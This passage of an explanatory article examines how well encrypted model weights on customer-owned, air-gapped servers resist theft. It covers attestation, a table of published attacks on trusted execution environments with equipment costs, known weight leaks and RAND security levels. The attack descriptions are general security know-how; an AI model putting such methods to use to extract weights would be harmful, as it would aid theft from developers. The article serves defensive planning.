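| Likely attackers | hobbyists who want credit | criminals, employees or states, who may want secrecy |
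| How the owner finds out | the crack appears online | perhaps never |
| What an update can do | protect new releases and versions | protect the next model |
| Online checks | possible, though they annoy players | impossible on an air-gapped machine |

The third row favours the model developer. A pirate can buy a game for €60 and work on it at home, but hardly anyone can order a Gemini server and take it apart. Customers who get one sign a contract, and a bank that let someone steal its supplier's model would face a lawsuit. A game publisher can't enforce its terms as effectively against millions of anonymous buyers.

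An unencrypted copy also takes little time to make. A hypothetical but plausible model of 500 gigabytes would take 40 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit network link, the speed of the network cards in Google's certified server. A developer can cap how fast data leaves its own data centres, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. At one megabyte per second, the same model would take almost six days to copy out, which gives the security team a chance to notice. The developer usually doesn't control the network on a customer's premises, so it can't count on such a cap there.

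### Encrypted weights and trusted execution environments

Encryption protects weights well while they are on a disk or in transit. The difficulty comes when the model runs. Suppose a model has just two weights, 3 and −2, and receives the inputs 5 and 4. It multiplies and adds:

3 × 5 + (−2) × 4 = 7

To hide the weights, the developer adds secret numbers to them, 10 to the first and 6 to the second, and stores 13 and 4. Anyone who runs the model with the stored numbers gets 81, which is useless. To get the right answer, the computer has to subtract the secret numbers first, and the true weights are then somewhere in the machine. Real encryption is much stronger than adding a number, but it has the same limitation. Cryptographers have methods for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but these are still far too slow for a large model.

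A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data encrypted and hidden even from whoever administers the machine. Decrypting the weights only inside it is meant to keep the machine's owner from seeing them. The main versions for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's Confidential Computing for GPUs. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes this kind of technology as protecting both the model's weights and the customer's prompts while they are in use.

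The details vary between products, but the general procedure has six steps:

1. The chip maker gives each processor secret keys and publishes certificates that let others recognise signatures made with them.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, but keeps the decryption key.
3. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-made computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside it.
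4. The processor signs a report containing this fingerprint. This step is called attestation, and it lets the machine prove what it is running.
5. The developer's server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the processor is genuine and is running exactly the approved software, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs through an encrypted channel, after the GPUs have passed attestation too.

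If everything works, a customer who copies the disk or the server's memory gets only encrypted data. If the customer changes the software, for instance by adding a line that saves the weights to a file, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives.

Attestation is stronger in one respect than a game's licence check, which runs on the pirate's own machine. The developer's server checks the attestation, and to pass, the customer would have to fake a signature made inside the chip.

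An air-gapped machine loses part of this advantage because it can't get the key from a distant server. The key has to arrive with the machine, or a separate device in the customer's building has to check the attestation and release the key. Either way, everything needed to decrypt the weights is on the customer's premises, and the protection depends on whether people there can extract secrets from the hardware.

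Chip makers mostly designed this technology for the opposite situation. *TEE.fail*, a research summary on Georgia Tech's website, describes users who upload data to servers they don't control and want protection from whoever runs them. A cloud company guards its buildings and would lose its business if customers caught it opening servers to read their data. When a developer installs weights on a customer's premises, the person trying to extract them may own the building.

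### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. The table combines entries from a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk with some other well-known attacks. "Software only" means the attack needs control of the server's software but no special equipment. A customer who runs the server may already have that control.

| Published | Attack | Protection affected | Equipment cost | Physical access |
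|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Intel SGX | software only | no |
| 2020 | Membuster | Intel SGX | about $170,000 | yes |
| 2023 | Downfall | Intel SGX | software only | no |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | software only | no |
| 2024 | TDXdown and Heckler | Intel TDX | software only | no |
| 2024 | HyperTheft | model weights in a protected environment | software only | no |
| December 2024 | BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | about $10 | yes, briefly |
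| February 2025 | flaw in AMD's microcode check | AMD SEV-SNP | software only | no |
| around 1 October 2025 | Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | about $50 | yes |
| around 1 October 2025 | WireTap | Intel SGX | under $1,000 | yes |
| 28 October 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly Nvidia | under $1,000 | yes |

An entry in the table doesn't mean that someone could have stolen a frontier model that year. CacheWarp, for example, let an attacker interfere with a protected program, whereas HyperTheft extracted weights from neural networks. Researchers also choose the targets and conditions of their attacks.

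Intel and AMD released updates to counter most of the software attacks. But an air-gapped server gets an update only when someone brings it to the machine. A customer who wants to exploit a known flaw has no reason to install the update, unless the developer can withhold the key from machines with old software.

The three attacks from the autumn of 2025 are more serious for weights on a customer's premises because they require physical access, which the customer has. In each, the attacker adds a device between the processor and its memory. Membuster had shown five years earlier that such an attack could work, but with equipment that cost about as much as a house. Battering RAM and WireTap used far cheaper equipment on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

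TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). It also worked on AMD's newest processors, which have a feature meant to stop an earlier kind of attack that observes encrypted memory.

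With a stolen attestation key, an unprotected machine can pass as a protected one. A developer's server could then accept the signature as valid and send the decryption key to a computer whose owner can read everything. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also helped the researchers defeat Nvidia's Confidential Computing and run AI workloads outside it.

The TEE.fail attack was published two months after Gemini became generally available on air-gapped machines. Google's certified server for the connected version uses Intel processors, DDR5 memory and Nvidia GPUs, the kinds of parts the researchers studied. No one seems to have demonstrated the attack on a Gemini server, which may have sensors, seals or other defences that an ordinary test machine lacks. Still, the researchers compromised the layer that those servers' attestation depends on.

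#### What the makers replied

Intel and AMD did not plan to fix the problem, SC Media reports. Neither company promises that its products will stop this kind of physical attack, and both had given the Battering RAM and WireTap researchers much the same answer. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs.

This position is reasonable in a guarded cloud data centre, where keeping strangers away from the servers is a separate job and may be cheaper than redesigning the processor. But buyers may not know about the exception. According to an Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the three attacks raise questions about exaggerated promises from companies that sell or rely on this technology. The excluded attacks are one of the main risks for a developer that installs weights on a customer's premises.

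A thorough fix would probably require new processors, and servers already installed would still have the old ones. Those servers would be like a game on sale with an outdated version of Denuvo, except that replacing a server costs far more than downloading a patch.

#### How long the hardware lasted

According to Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's first GPU with Confidential Computing shipped in 2023. TEE.fail appeared about two years later, and that interval is the closest equivalent to a time to crack. Two years may be far too long or too short as an estimate of how long weights would stay secret.

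Two years may be an overestimate because intelligence agencies don't publish their attacks as academics do, so a state may have had a similar method earlier. Those two years have also passed, and someone who steals a server today only has to repeat the published attack, just as pirates in 2026 could adapt an existing bypass to a new game.

But the figure covers only the time until an attack worked in a laboratory. A thief would also need undisturbed access to a machine in use, people with unusual skills, and a way around whatever tamper protection the server maker has added. These obstacles could add months or stop most thieves. No published test shows how long a skilled team would need to get the weights out of a commercial server with all its protections in place.

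### Leaks by people with access

The two best-known leaks of model weights required no attack on hardware. One was the leak of LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked copy was compressed and contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from.

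Neither case is much evidence about encrypted weights, because both companies had given people files they could simply copy. A trusted execution environment would have stopped both leaks, unless someone was prepared to attack the hardware. It is worth using even after TEE.fail, because stealing the weights would then take equipment, skill and time with an opened server, rather than one careless employee and a few minutes.

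The leaks show that a promise of confidentiality gives little protection once many people have a copy. The weights got out even though Meta had selected its recipients and Mistral knew its customers. Both companies found out quickly because the people who leaked the weights wanted others to use them. A thief who sold the weights privately would have left the companies with much less evidence.

Encryption also can't protect the weights from everyone, because someone at the developer has to hold the keys and approve the software that receives them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If so, a thief might find it easier to steal them from the developer than from a customer's server.

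### Protection graded by attacker

The developer therefore has to decide whom to keep out. The most widely used scale is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker each should probably stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the researchers also identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each.

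| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | professionals looking for an easy target | one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
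| SL5 | top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

The levels measure the attacker's effort rather than how long weights will stay secret, but the durations in the last column give a rough idea of that time. Protection that just meets SL3 should withstand ten professionals for several months, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up in cyber ability. The same protection might fail in weeks against a state.

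The equipment for TEE.fail costs no more than the budget RAND assigns to an amateur, although an amateur couldn't have done the research. When a difficult attack needs only cheap equipment, protection against it depends on how few people know how to carry it out, and that number usually grows after publication.

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. They also recommend confidential computing, the general name for this use of trusted execution environments. Installing weights at customers' sites follows the second recommendation but not the first.

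Nobody seems to have replaced RAND's levels, but later work has built on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, turns the highest level into more specific requirements for the data centres of frontier AI developers. A later RAND report applies five levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads.

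A standard for AI data centres is little help to a developer whose model runs in a bank's server room. Los Alamos has experience guarding nuclear secrets and might meet a high level of security. A typical company can't defend itself against a determined state and has little reason to pay for such a defence when the weights belong to someone else.

#### More customers, less delay

One theft ends the delay everywhere, so the weakest site matters most. Suppose the weights have a 1 percent chance of being stolen from each customer's site each year, independently of the other sites. This number is invented, and very optimistic for most companies.

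| Sites with the model | Chance of a theft in the first year | Time until a theft is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 10 | 10% | almost 7 years |
| 50 | 39% | 17 months |
| 200 | 87% | 4 months |

Weights held at a single customer site would probably stay secret until they were no longer useful. With 200 equally careful sites, the expected time before a leak is only about as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models, because a leak at any one site exposes the weights.

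In reality, the sites would use the same few kinds of chip, so a class break could expose all of them at once.

The server's location also affects how long the weights stay secret. Driggers suggested offering private Gemini servers in smaller countries where Google has no data centre and the law requires data to stay in the country. The government of such a country could order a company to hand over a server, or search the building with a warrant, and might not tell Google.

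### Thefts nobody notices

Game publishers nearly always learn when their protection has failed, because crackers want credit and pirates want the game. A state that steals a model has reason to keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would end its advantage over everyone else and might lead the developer to investigate. A criminal group might also prefer to keep a stolen model secret if it uses the model for fraud.

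It is hard to learn much from the absence of a known leak. Suppose that a game and a model each have a 30 percent chance of losing their protection in the first year, and that the public finds out about 95 percent of cracks but only 10 percent of weight thefts. After a year without news of either, the chance that someone has secretly cracked the game is only 2 percent, while the chance that someone has stolen the weights is still 28 percent.

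A developer can improve its chances of noticing a theft by giving each customer a copy with a different watermark, which would identify the source of a leak. It can also inspect returned servers, and Driggers's tamper marker would help with that. But a watermark is useful only if the developer sees the leaked copy, and a tamper marker only if the server detects the attack. Both may fail to reveal an attacker who reads out a key without disturbing the machine.

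Even a developer that discovers a theft has few options. Chip makers can withdraw trust from a stolen attestation key so the key can't unlock the next model. The developer can refuse to send the customer updates and can replace the servers. None of these measures protects weights that someone has already decrypted and copied.

Developers could instead set a date in advance, after which they assume that someone has stolen the weights. For a server at a company without special security, that date might be a few months after installation if the model is valuable enough to interest a state. For a single machine at a place like Los Alamos, it might be years after. These are guesses, because nobody has published a measured time for either. A developer using this approach would install a dangerous model on a customer's premises only if defenders could be ready by that date, and it wouldn't extend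 the date just because nobody had reported a theft.
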